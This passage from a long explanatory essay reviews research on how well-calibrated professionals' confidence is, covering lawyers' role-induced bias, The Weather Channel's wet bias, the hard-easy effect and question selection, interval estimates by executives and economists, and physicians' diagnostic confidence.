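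The fullest earlier study was Marijke Malsch's (1990) of criminal lawyers in the Netherlands. According to Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, the more confident Dutch lawyers were more likely to succeed, and specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. Years in practice made no difference there either. These results fit Keren's argument that people learn calibration from cases that resemble each other. A lawyer may learn less about the odds from thirty years of assorted disputes than from five years of drug cases. The American survey measured experience only by years in practice, so it could not test this. Its more experienced lawyers may also have been handling harder cases.

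Lawyers may also fail to notice their mistakes. At the second interview, the researchers did not remind them of the goals they had set, and 66% said they had met their goal, though only 57% had. The 66% was very close to the 64% they had predicted, so lawyers who checked their calibration from memory would have found nothing to correct. Of the 208 who had missed their goals, two thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the outcome.

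Some of those lawyers may have had good reason to be pleased, because new evidence can make a disappointing settlement a sensible one. But people who are content with a result have little reason to ask why their forecast was wrong. A weather forecaster who predicted a dry day can't reinterpret a wet rain gauge. If lawyers' commitment to a case affects how they remember their goal, then the role makes the feedback less reliable, and the two explanations largely stop competing.

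### Assigning the sides at random

Lawyers choose their cases, and this could produce overconfidence even if the advocate's role does not. If several lawyers read the same file, some may overestimate the client's chances and others may underestimate them. Those who think the case is strong are the most likely to take it, so lawyers would tend to represent clients whose chances they had overestimated from the start. Eigen and Listokin raised this problem with the survey evidence in 2012. Assigning the sides at random avoids this problem.

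Several studies have found that people assigned to one side of a dispute overestimate its strength. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) traces this research back to Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) and Babcock and colleagues (1995), who had students, including law students, play the parties to a dispute about facts. After half an hour of preparation, the students overestimated the strength of their own side, and many pairs failed to reach a settlement as a result. Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the finding in 2019. Eigen and Listokin surveyed students at the end of moot court competitions, in which students argue invented appeals. These students, who had typically spent more than 30 hours on their side of the case, were also biased towards it. At three of the four law schools, the assignment of sides was effectively random.

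Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School tested whether the bias would appear faster than that, on a purely legal question. Between 2016 and 2019, 391 students at two leading law schools argued *U.S. v. Newman*, an insider-trading case, as if before the Supreme Court. They worked in groups of three, with one student representing the government, one the defendant and one acting as a judge. Most had 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and ten minutes to argue. They then predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

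Half the students who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the student judges. The difference between the two groups of advocates was 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 41). It was almost the same, at 29 points, in the one semester when students were told five days in advance which side they would argue.

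The real Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so nobody can say which students were right. But random assignment means the two groups should have held the same views on average, so at least one of them must have been wrong. The 30 points measure how many students picked each side, so a student who shifts from 49% to 51% counts as a complete change of mind. Spamann reports that the students' stated probabilities give a similar but less precise picture. He also notes that a 30-point difference is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

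These students had no client to impress and earned nothing from their predictions. Their bias supports the claim that advocacy distorts judgment, but counts against the idea that advocates exaggerate because someone rewards them for it. Spamann cites Engel and Glöckner (2013), who found that the bias persists after the role ends, when the person no longer has a motive to favour either side. A likely explanation is that someone who has spent half an hour collecting arguments for the government has more of those arguments in mind when asked who will win.

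In the Warsaw study of bridge players, defenders and declarers wanted opposite results but gave much the same probabilities. Bridge players don't have to argue for their side, so wanting to win may distort judgment less than arguing does. This is only a suggestion, since the auction rather than chance decides who becomes the declarer, and no experiment here directly compared wanting to win with arguing.

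Spamann also tested a simple remedy in two of the semesters. Before making their predictions, a random half of the students read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The bias was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among other students who had received their side in class but did not see the reminder. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a sizeable benefit.

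Babcock and colleagues (1997) found that asking people in a simulated dispute to write down the weaknesses of their own case removed the bias and the failed negotiations that went with it. A similar exercise had no effect on the confidence of practising lawyers. Before 212 of the lawyers in their study stated a probability, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked them to give reasons why they might miss their goal. Their mean confidence was 64.3%, the same as that of the other 269 lawyers. Eighteen of the 212 would not give any reason. Those who did mostly blamed the facts of the case or the judge and jury, and only 3% gave the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers involved as their first reason. The researchers suggest that people resist such exercises more when the case is real and their own.

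Not all of this overconfidence can come from representing clients. *Optimistic Overconfidence* surveyed 629 students at the University of Illinois just before or as they began law school. On average, they expected to finish ahead of 75% of their class, and their predictions were essentially unrelated to the grades they later earned. The same article cites a survey in which nearly 90% of American magistrate judges believed that higher courts overturned their decisions less often than those of most of their peers. Judges have no clients and are supposed to be impartial. Both surveys asked people to rank themselves against others, and ranking oneself too high is a different kind of overconfidence from claiming 90% confidence and being right 70% of the time. But the results suggest that lawyers may be overconfident before their first case and may remain so after they stop representing clients.

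### A weather forecaster with an audience to keep

The Weather Channel allows a different test, because its forecasters predict the same weather as the National Weather Service and learn the results just as fast. Unlike the Service, the company needs viewers. If quick feedback were enough to make forecasters well calibrated, the company's probabilities should be about as good as the government's.

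Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 of the company's online forecasts for 42 American locations, made between November 2004 and January 2006. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, its most common same-day forecast, it rained only 5.5% of the time. In the warm season, the average same-day forecast was 26%, and rain fell in 18% of cases.

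Forecasters call this a wet bias, and the usual explanation is commercial. People blame the forecaster when they get wet after a dry forecast but rarely complain when they carry an umbrella for nothing. In a book passage quoted by Econlib, the statistician Nate Silver describes the bias as deliberate and says the company admits it. His source, Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told him that if the forecasts had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble".

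Bickel and Kim also relied on Rose, who explained the company's procedures to them, but they gave a more technical reason. The forecasters edited a description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. A program then made the smallest changes to the probabilities that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as almost the same.

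The forecasts alone can't show whether the wet bias comes from customers' preferences or from the software, because either would lead to overstated chances of rain at the low probabilities where people decide to leave the umbrella at home. The two explanations could also both be true, since a company whose customers prefer a wet bias has little reason to fix software that produces one.

There is better evidence of deliberate distortion around 50%. Sharp (2012), in *tut tut tut looks like rain*, quotes an article in which Silver reports that The Weather Channel avoided 50% for many years because customers might find it indecisive, and moved such forecasts to 40% or 60%. Bickel and Kim's figures confirm this for longer ranges. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 95 were for 50% and 4,082 were for 60%. Human forecasters rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so the avoidance must have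 been part of the computer system. In same-day forecasts, which people did edit, 50% was slightly more common than 40% or 60%. Bickel and colleagues later blamed the poor calibration beyond six days on the company's wish to avoid 50%.

By 2008 to 2010, the wet bias in one-day forecasts had almost disappeared in the warm season but had grown in the cool season. In the larger comparison by Bickel and colleagues, The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts averaged 22.5% in the warm season, when it rained 21.8% of the time, a gap of less than 1 percentage point, compared with about 6 in Bickel and Kim's data. In the cool season the forecasts averaged 24.8% and it rained 21.6% of the time, a gap of about 3 points, compared with about 1 before. On average, the warm-season forecasts were closer to the actual frequency of rain than those of the Weather Service, which were too low. In California and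 Nevada, according to Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *TWC West*, it rained 16% of the time when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance and only 46% of the time when it forecast 60%. The 46% figure is what one would expect if many of the 60% forecasts should have been 50% or less.

Local television stations did worse than either service. Olson's *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (2014) compares all three and finds that local forecasters consistently predicted far too much rain. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) reports that The Weather Channel and AccuWeather, another commercial service, overstated the chance of rain, while the Weather Service stayed closer to actual rainfall. This ordering fits the commercial explanation, although local stations may have less forecasting skill as well as more need to please viewers.

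Knowing that an expert has an incentive to misstate confidence is not enough to predict which way the expert will err. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it was in effect 80% confident of a dry day, but the day stayed dry 94.5% of the time, so it was underconfident. Its audience punished unexpected rain more than unexpected dry weather, and the company shifted its forecasts toward rain. The same pressure would make a lawyer overconfident if clients leave lawyers who express doubt, and underconfident if clients are angrier about a broken promise than a gloomy forecast.

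These distortions also differ in how much harm they do. Recalibration could correct The Weather Channel's "20%" to about 5% with little loss, because the company still gave lower numbers to drier days. Moving 50% to 40% or 60% is harder to undo, because a reader who sees 60% cannot tell whether the forecast began as 60% or 50%.

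## The case that hard questions and question formats create much of the overconfidence

Part of the difference in calibration between professions may come from the tests, although the feedback and role explanations both assume that some professions really are better calibrated than others. If the professions swapped tests, their ranking might change. Weather forecasters judge whatever weather is on the way, and at a typical American station it stays dry in nearly four out of five half-day periods. Researchers who test other experts often write their own questions, which tend to be hard. Some also ask for a range of values instead of a probability, and the form of the question may have affected the results even among the four temperature forecasters in Denver.

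### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. People who got fewer than about 75% of two-choice questions right were overconfident, and those who got more right were underconfident. Researchers call this the hard-easy effect, and many later studies have found it.

The effect arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a group of engineers averages 75% confidence on each of two tests, but gets 85% right on the easy one and 65% on the hard one. They are underconfident by 10 points on the easy test and overconfident by 10 on the hard one. Anyone comparing them with another profession could make them look underconfident or overconfident by choosing the test. The same problem affects comparisons within a profession, such as between physicians who judge easy cases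 and those who judge hard ones.

Some of the hard-easy effect may be a statistical artifact, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. Accuracy affects both how hard a test looks and how overconfident people look, so luck changes both at once. Suppose two groups are both 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. On one short test, the first group happens to get 80% right and the second 70%. The first now looks underconfident by 5 points and the second overconfident by 5, so the results show a hard-easy effect even though both groups are well calibrated in the long run.

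### Random questions and chosen ones

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people are well calibrated about the world but that quiz questions are not a fair sample of it. On their theory, someone who doesn't know an answer looks for a clue and bases their confidence on how often that clue is right. A German asked which of two cities is larger might remember that only one has a football team in the top division. In West Germany in 1988–89, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs, so someone who relied on this clue and said "90% sure" each time would be well calibrated across all of them.

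Confidence based on a clue becomes too high if someone chooses comparisons where the clue fails, and quiz writers favor such questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong.

To test the theory, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz to name the larger city in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the general-knowledge questions, mean confidence was 66.7% and accuracy was 52.9%, so the students were overconfident by about 14 points. On the city pairs, mean confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new sample of cities, overconfidence was 2 to 4 points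 on the city pairs and 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions.

After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, these estimates were only about one answer too low, although the students' confidence in individual answers implied about seven more correct answers than they got. They apparently knew how they usually did on such quizzes but didn't use that knowledge when they rated their confidence in a single answer. On the city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine answers in 50.

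Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) objected that the city pairs were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole result. They had people compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education, and found overconfidence again. Accuracy for voting and education was about 50%, no better than chance.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to rule out a different objection, that the subject matter explained the results. They picked 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the overconfidence returned. This doesn't answer Griffin and Tversky's objection. Picking questions because many students got them wrong lowers accuracy without lowering confidence to match, so it would produce overconfidence under either theory.

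A better test compares random and chosen questions of equal difficulty. Juslin and colleagues collected results from 35 sets of two-choice questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world, and 95 sets that researchers had chosen in some other or unstated way. Mean confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 72% on the random sets and 64% on the chosen ones, so overconfidence was 1 point on the random sets and 9 points on the chosen ones. When they matched hard sets at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 5 points for random questions and 10 for chosen ones.

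Random sampling therefore seems to remove about half of the overconfidence on hard questions, and difficulty alone does not explain the difference. But the matched comparison included only 12 random sets, and about half of the 35 random sets came from the researchers' own laboratory. The researchers also excluded tests on topics in which people had extensive professional experience. Their review is strong evidence against treating quiz results as a measure of human overconfidence in general, but it contains no direct evidence about professions.

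Question-writers cannot have caused some of the overconfidence found outside the laboratory. Keren's amateur bridge players were overconfident in a tournament, where the cards are dealt at random, and the American lawyers were overconfident about their own cases.

Evidence also suggests that the way people think about a question contributes to overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had 68 volunteers answer ten questions normally, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. The sets were equally difficult, but overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. If the choice of questions were the only cause of overconfidence, writing down reasons should not have made people less confident.

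Only 2.3 points of the improvement came from a fall in mean confidence. The other 4 points came from a rise in accuracy that could have been luck. In a second experiment, people who wrote one reason against their own answer became slightly better calibrated, while people who wrote one reason in favour of it did not. The first group's overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, which could also have been chance.

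### How random error bends the calibration curve

Even an expert with sound judgment may sometimes put different numbers on the same degree of certainty. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that this random error could explain why studies that sorted judgments by the true probability of an event generally found underconfidence, while studies that sorted them by stated confidence usually found overconfidence.

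Suppose an expert judges 800 cases, each with several possible answers. The cases fall into four groups of 200, in which the expert's true chance of being right is 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The expert senses these chances correctly, but states a number that is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | True chance of being right | Share that prove right |
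|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 200 | 50% for half, 70% for half | 60% |
| 70% | 200 | 60% for half, 80% for half | 70% |
| 80% | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 80% |

The expert's mean confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so overall overconfidence is zero. But the calibration curve is too flat, so the expert looks underconfident at 40% and 50% and overconfident at 80% and 90%. The expected calibration error is 0.05. Every case the expert rates at 90% is an 80% case rated too high, because there are no 100% cases to rate too low.

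If a researcher sorts the same verdicts by their true chance, the expert's average confidence is exactly right in every group. On a real scale, the average would be too low near the top, because a person who should say 100% can only err downwards. The same people can therefore look overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in another.

Someone who relies on this expert should still read "90%" as 80%, whatever the cause. But the flat curve does not show that the expert overrates their own judgment.

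Errors that are equally likely to go up or down cancel out in the average, so they can't produce a gap like the lawyers' 7 points, though they could help explain why the lawyers' calibration curve was too flat. Errors at the ends of the scale don't cancel out, because someone who is purely guessing on a two-choice test can only err upwards from 50%. Juslin and colleagues estimated the random error from their own laboratory's data and calculated that it would create about 6 points of overconfidence on questions that people get right half the time, and 6 points of underconfidence on questions that everyone gets right.

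The ends of the response scale don't explain the lawyers' overconfidence. The lawyers could state chances well below 50%, so the ends of the scale would tend to push their answers towards the middle. But their mean confidence was 64%, which is further from the middle than their 57% success rate.

Random error may nevertheless explain much of the hard-easy effect. Across all 35 random question sets, the trend implied about 12 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy. Juslin and colleagues corrected for the ends of the scale in the 17 sets from their own laboratory. They also measured difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same luck could not affect both. After these corrections, the trend implied only 3 points. They warn that errors in the two corrections could add up. The remaining trend was also so uncertain that the true effect could be anywhere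 from zero to most of its original size.

### Why ranges so often miss

Professionals have some of their worst results when researchers ask them for intervals. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker (1992) asked people in advertising, the oil industry and money management for ranges that they were 90% or 95% sure contained the true value. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that the ranges typically contained it only 40% to 60% of the time. Such errors can be expensive. Russo and Schoemaker described an American manufacturer that planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range of likely sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

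Random error does more damage to a range than to a probability, because moving a range away from the truth in either direction makes it more likely to miss. Suppose a range is just wide enough to contain the truth 90% of the time. If random error as large as the original uncertainty shifts the range's centre, and both follow a bell curve, the range will contain the truth only about 76% of the time. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in ranges to random error, and a smaller part to people staying too close to their first guess.

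Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe the problem as putting too much probability near one's favoured answer and too little on values far from it. But *Wide of the Mark* found that people spread their probabilities too widely when judging chance events whose probabilities were known. This suggests that the format alone doesn't explain narrow ranges, which may appear mainly when people have to judge the limits of their own knowledge.

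McKenzie and colleagues found that expertise made little difference to how often people's 90% ranges contained the correct answer. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals for ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry, so each group had expertise in one subject but not the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

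On questions with a percentage as the answer, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be chance. The experts knew more and centred their ranges closer to the truth, but they also made them narrower, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. On questions about other quantities, such as the number of students or a company's revenue, the experts' ranges contained the truth 43% of the time and the novices' 36%. The experts' ranges were again centred closer to the truth, but they were not narrower overall.

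Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the client needs. An estimate that a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000 is more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, and many people would still prefer the narrower range even if the house sold for $525,000. McKenzie and colleagues add that a client can see at once how narrow a range is, but may wait years to learn whether it was right. Experts may therefore get more credit for being precise than blame for being wrong. This would be a form of the role explanation, although the study didn't test it.

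Clients may also overestimate how often experts' ranges contain the truth. The researchers described the percentage questions to another 136 students, who predicted that 75% of the experts' ranges and 48% of the novices' would contain it. Their prediction was fairly close for the novices but about 30 points too high for the experts.

Experts do better against novices in some other tests. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, where people chose answers and rated their confidence. The experts were generally less overconfident. However, they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the nonexperts were in theirs, and on one standard measure their confidence ratings were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

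Results for intervals also vary between professions. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Önkal and others in which currency professionals predicted exchange rates better than well-informed amateurs, but gave 90% ranges that were no better. Their review also covers a 1982 study by Tomassini and others in which auditors did much better.

| Experts | Stated confidence in the range | How often it contained the truth |
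|---|---|---|
| Advertising, oil and money-management professionals | 90% or 95% | 40–60% |
| Currency professionals | 90% | 40–56% |
| Technology professionals and students on their own subjects, percentage questions | 90% | 44% |
| Auditors on account balances | 98% | 93% |
| Denver weather forecasters, ranges built in steps | 75% | 73% |

The last two rows show that people asked for ranges aren't always overconfident. The Denver forecasters saw the actual temperature every day, which fits the feedback explanation. The auditors' 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. They were judging the kind of figures they checked at work, but the researchers had also trained them in detail and let them revise their answers.

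### Executives and economists

Finance executives are as poorly calibrated as other managers, even when they forecast something as familiar as the stock market. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of American stock returns over ten years. The market's return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. This is weaker evidence than 13,300 independent forecasts would be, because all the executives in a given survey were forecasting the same return, and one crash could make nearly all of them wrong at once.

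Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of professional economists to divide their probability among ranges of economic growth and inflation. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the uncertainty in these forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the errors that followed. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average squared error was two to four times what the economists' stated uncertainty implied. If the errors followed a bell curve, the economists' 90% ranges would have contained the actual figure between 59% and 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists were on average slightly underconfident.

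The pattern remains when the pandemic years are left out, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Chance could explain the overconfidence in the growth forecasts, except in those made seven and eight quarters ahead. The inflation results are compatible with good calibration at every forecast horizon. Some economists regularly stated more than twice as much uncertainty about next year's growth as others did.

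Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a larger gap in the same survey. As Psychology & Psychiatry Journal reported in *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time, with little sign that they were too optimistic about the economy. The two results are not directly comparable because the New York Fed's measure depends on the size of the error, which a count of right and wrong forecasts ignores.

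A flaw in the forecasters' reasoning may be partly responsible. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, studied how panel members revised their forecasts and traced the members' biases to too much trust in information that others did not have.

The change from underconfidence to overconfidence at longer ranges looks like the hard-easy effect. Nobody picked trick questions, and the survey uses the same format for near and distant forecasts, so neither question selection nor format is likely to have caused the change. But an economist who forecasts two years ahead faces a harder question and also waits much longer for the answer, so slow feedback could produce the same pattern.

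## What the evidence on physicians says about the three explanations

Physicians are a good test because all three explanations apply to them. They learn how some patients fare but not others, their patients want reassurance, and researchers often test them on cases chosen to be hard. Any one of these could make physicians overconfident, so finding overconfidence does not show which one is responsible. But the explanations lead to different predictions.

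If feedback determines calibration, physicians should be well calibrated about outcomes they see soon and often, and poorly calibrated about diagnoses that nobody confirms. Years of practice should help only where physicians learn the results. If the professional role matters most, physicians should err in the direction their role rewards. Those whose patients want a definite answer should be too confident in their diagnoses, and those who dread missing a dangerous disease should overestimate its probability. These errors should shrink in an anonymous survey unless they have become a habit. If overconfidence comes from how calibration is tested, it should be large on hard cases and small or reversed on easy ones. It should also mostly disappear when physicians judge their patients as they arrive, rather than cases chosen for a test.

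### Pneumonia in real patients

The clinic study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, published in 1981, comes closest to that last condition. The physicians were treating people who might have pneumonia, so nobody had picked the cases to be difficult, and they still overestimated the probability of pneumonia. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* cites the book *Risk Intelligence* as reporting that when the physicians gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it.

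In section 1's terms, these physicians both overestimated the probability of a disease and trusted their own verdict too much, since a 90% estimate amounts to a verdict of "pneumonia". Forecasts of 90% that come true 15% of the time have an average Brier score of 0.69, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

The physicians' judgments still contained information, although their stated probabilities expressed it badly. The physicians responded to differences in how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was, and they appeared to account properly for how common pneumonia was. Replacing "90%" with 15% would lower the score for those patients to 0.13.

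The numbers may have been high because physicians did not mean them as probabilities. Missing a case of pneumonia can be much worse than treating someone who doesn't have it, so a physician who says "90%" may mean that the patient is too risky to send home.

But a physician can be cautious without inflating a probability. Suppose leaving pneumonia untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The physician should then treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 10%, because at exactly 10% the two expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). This threshold already accounts for the harm of a missed case, so a physician who also raised the probability would count that harm twice.

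Physicians do seem to use thresholds. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most physicians acted as though the patient had pneumonia once their stated probability passed a threshold, which varied widely between physicians. *Testing and Treatment Thresholds for Pediatric Pneumonia in the Emergency Department* surveyed 208 physicians, mostly in children's hospitals. Half of them would test for pneumonia at a probability of 17.6%, and half would treat it at 66.1%. Physicians who will order a test at a probability below 20% don't need to say 90% to justify it. Thresholds may have varied because some physicians worried more about missed cases, or because physicians who worried equally used the numbers differently, with one saying 30% where another would say 60%.

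A better test uses hypothetical cases, where no patient can be harmed. *Accuracy of practitioner estimates of probability of diagnosis before and after testing* (Morgan, 2021) reports a survey of 553 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in eight American states. The respondents estimated the probability of disease in four written scenarios, for which an expert panel took the correct answers from published research. They still overestimated the probability in every scenario. Attending physicians, the most senior group, put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when the evidence supports 46% to 65%, and the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when the evidence supports 3% to 9% (AuntMinnie, *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*).

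This makes deliberate caution an unlikely explanation, although a habit formed with real patients could carry over to a survey. The same survey suggests a simpler cause. After a negative X-ray, the attending physicians still gave pneumonia a 50% chance, although the evidence supports 10% to 19%. *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, had earlier reported that physicians treating patients with coughs similarly misused normal findings, the signs that point away from disease. They suggested that people find it hard to think about absent problems and that patients talk mostly about what is wrong. Physicians who give too little weight to reassuring evidence will overestimate the chance of disease even if they are not trying to be cautious.

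Physicians don't always err towards the more serious answer, either. The Physician's Weekly article *Clinicians tend to underestimate severe pneumonia risk, study finds* describes a study in which clinicians predicted how ill children with pneumonia would become. The clinicians had classed as moderate 178 (74%) of the 242 children who developed severe disease and 52 of the 73 with very severe disease. If fear of missing a dangerous case regularly made clinicians rate cases as more serious, it should have done so here. The clinicians chose categories rather than stating probabilities, so the study can't show how sure they were.

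### Thirty-six hard cases

*Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known comparison of physicians at different stages of their careers. The researchers wrote two-to-four-page summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (physicians still in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centres. The summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have revealed the diagnosis, according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005).

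Participants listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted a list as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere on it. To measure confidence, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to seek help with the case.

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
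| Mismatches that were overconfident | 25% | 41% | 36% |
| Correct when confident | 63% | 59% | 68% |
| Correct when not confident | 19% | 35% | 38% |

The last two rows and the students' 26% are approximate because they come from combining the published percentages. Faculty members were right about two thirds of the time when they were confident and less than 40% of the time when they wanted help, so confidence was informative. But in about 13% of all their cases, they were wrong and saw little need to ask for help.

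Experience improved physicians' diagnoses more than their ability to judge whether those diagnoses were right. Faculty were right more often than residents, but confidence matched correctness about equally often in the two groups. It matched most often among students, and Friedman's explanation is that they knew the cases were far beyond them.

Underconfidence was more common than overconfidence in all three groups. This looks surprising, because participants got these hard cases right only 40% of the time, and the hard-easy effect predicts marked overconfidence at that level. The way the study measured confidence may explain the result. A physician who is 80% sure of a dangerous diagnosis might sensibly phone a colleague anyway, and the study would record low confidence. The scoring also made underconfidence more likely, since someone who listed several possible diagnoses could be marked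 "correct" without having much reason to feel sure of any of them. The study is sound evidence about discrimination, but it can't show whether physicians' confidence is too high or too low.

### Accuracy fell and confidence barely moved

In 2013, Ashley Meyer, a cognitive psychologist at Baylor, and her colleagues asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two chosen to be easier and two harder. The internists received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. Meyer explains in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* that earlier medical researchers had tried to infer confidence from physicians' notes in patients' records, whereas psychologists ask for a rating. Her study used a scale from 0 to 10.

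The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their mean confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

Because a rating on a scale is not a probability, those ratings can't be read as 72% and 64% to show that physicians were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. A physician who marks 7 may mean "fairly sure" and might say 50% if asked for the chance of being right. Comparing the two kinds of case is safer. Whatever a rating near 7 means, it can't be a good guide to accuracy if physicians give it both to diagnoses that are right more than half the time and to diagnoses that are right about one time in 17.

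Physicians who rated their confidence higher also asked for fewer additional tests. They requested more reference materials for harder cases but, as Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* notes, not more second opinions or referrals. KevinMD's *How should physicians hear back about their diagnostic errors* (2019) says more generally that low confidence may lead to too much testing and high confidence to too little.

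Two hard cases are a small basis for conclusions about medicine. A case that 94% of physicians get wrong is probably misleading as well as difficult, like the question about New York and Rome. Physicians who are misled by it might still be well calibrated over a year of ordinary patients.

Researchers have good reason to choose hard cases, since they can't learn about errors from a test that everyone passes. But the choice of cases largely determines the result. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), who tested undergraduates, not physicians, described their selection unusually clearly in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*. They kept only the cases that people in a pilot study got right between 40% and 60% of the time.

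Selection doesn't explain everything, because confidence can rise faster than accuracy within a single case. Hong and colleagues describe an older study by Oskamp, in which clinicians judged one patient several times as they received more information. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. If anything, the added information should have made the case easier, so the hard-easy effect would predict less overconfidence rather than more.

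Confidence predicted accuracy better in a study of dentistry that covered a wider range of cases. Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, gave 71 dentists and 181 students seven cases with photographs and five possible diagnoses each. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 70% across the cases, while mean confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10. Still, each extra point of confidence went with about 26% higher odds of a correct answer, so if a rating of 5 went with a 50% chance of being right, a rating of 10 would go with about 76%. Participants did worst on a facial palsy, another misleading item, and their confidence ratings gave little warning of it. Some recognized the condition but chose the wrong side of the face. The healthy side pulls the mouth towards itself and can look like the affected one.

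### A test designed to be fair to physicians

In the preprint *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the features of earlier studies that make overconfidence likely. They wrote 60 realistic descriptions of patients with sudden headaches. Half contained at least one "red flag", such as fever or a stiff neck, that official guidelines treat as a reason for urgent investigation. Fifty-two French physicians (19 general practitioners, 18 emergency physicians and 15 neurologists) decided whether each case was urgent. They then marked their confidence on a line running from "I make my decision randomly", which counted as 50%, to "I am sure of my decision", which counted as 100%. Unlike a rating out of 10, this scale has ends that correspond to actual chances of being right.

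The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and their mean confidence was 87.5%, so they were overconfident by about 9 points. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. The 9-point gap is much smaller than the harder cases in Meyer's study suggest, but it remained despite a deliberate effort to avoid producing it.

Difficulty seems to explain most of what was left. Physicians answered the typical case correctly 87% of the time when it had no red flags or at least two, but 58% of the time when it had only one. Mean confidence did not differ detectably between these groups. If it was about 87% throughout, the physicians were close to well calibrated on the clear cases and overconfident by nearly 30 percentage points on the ambiguous ones.

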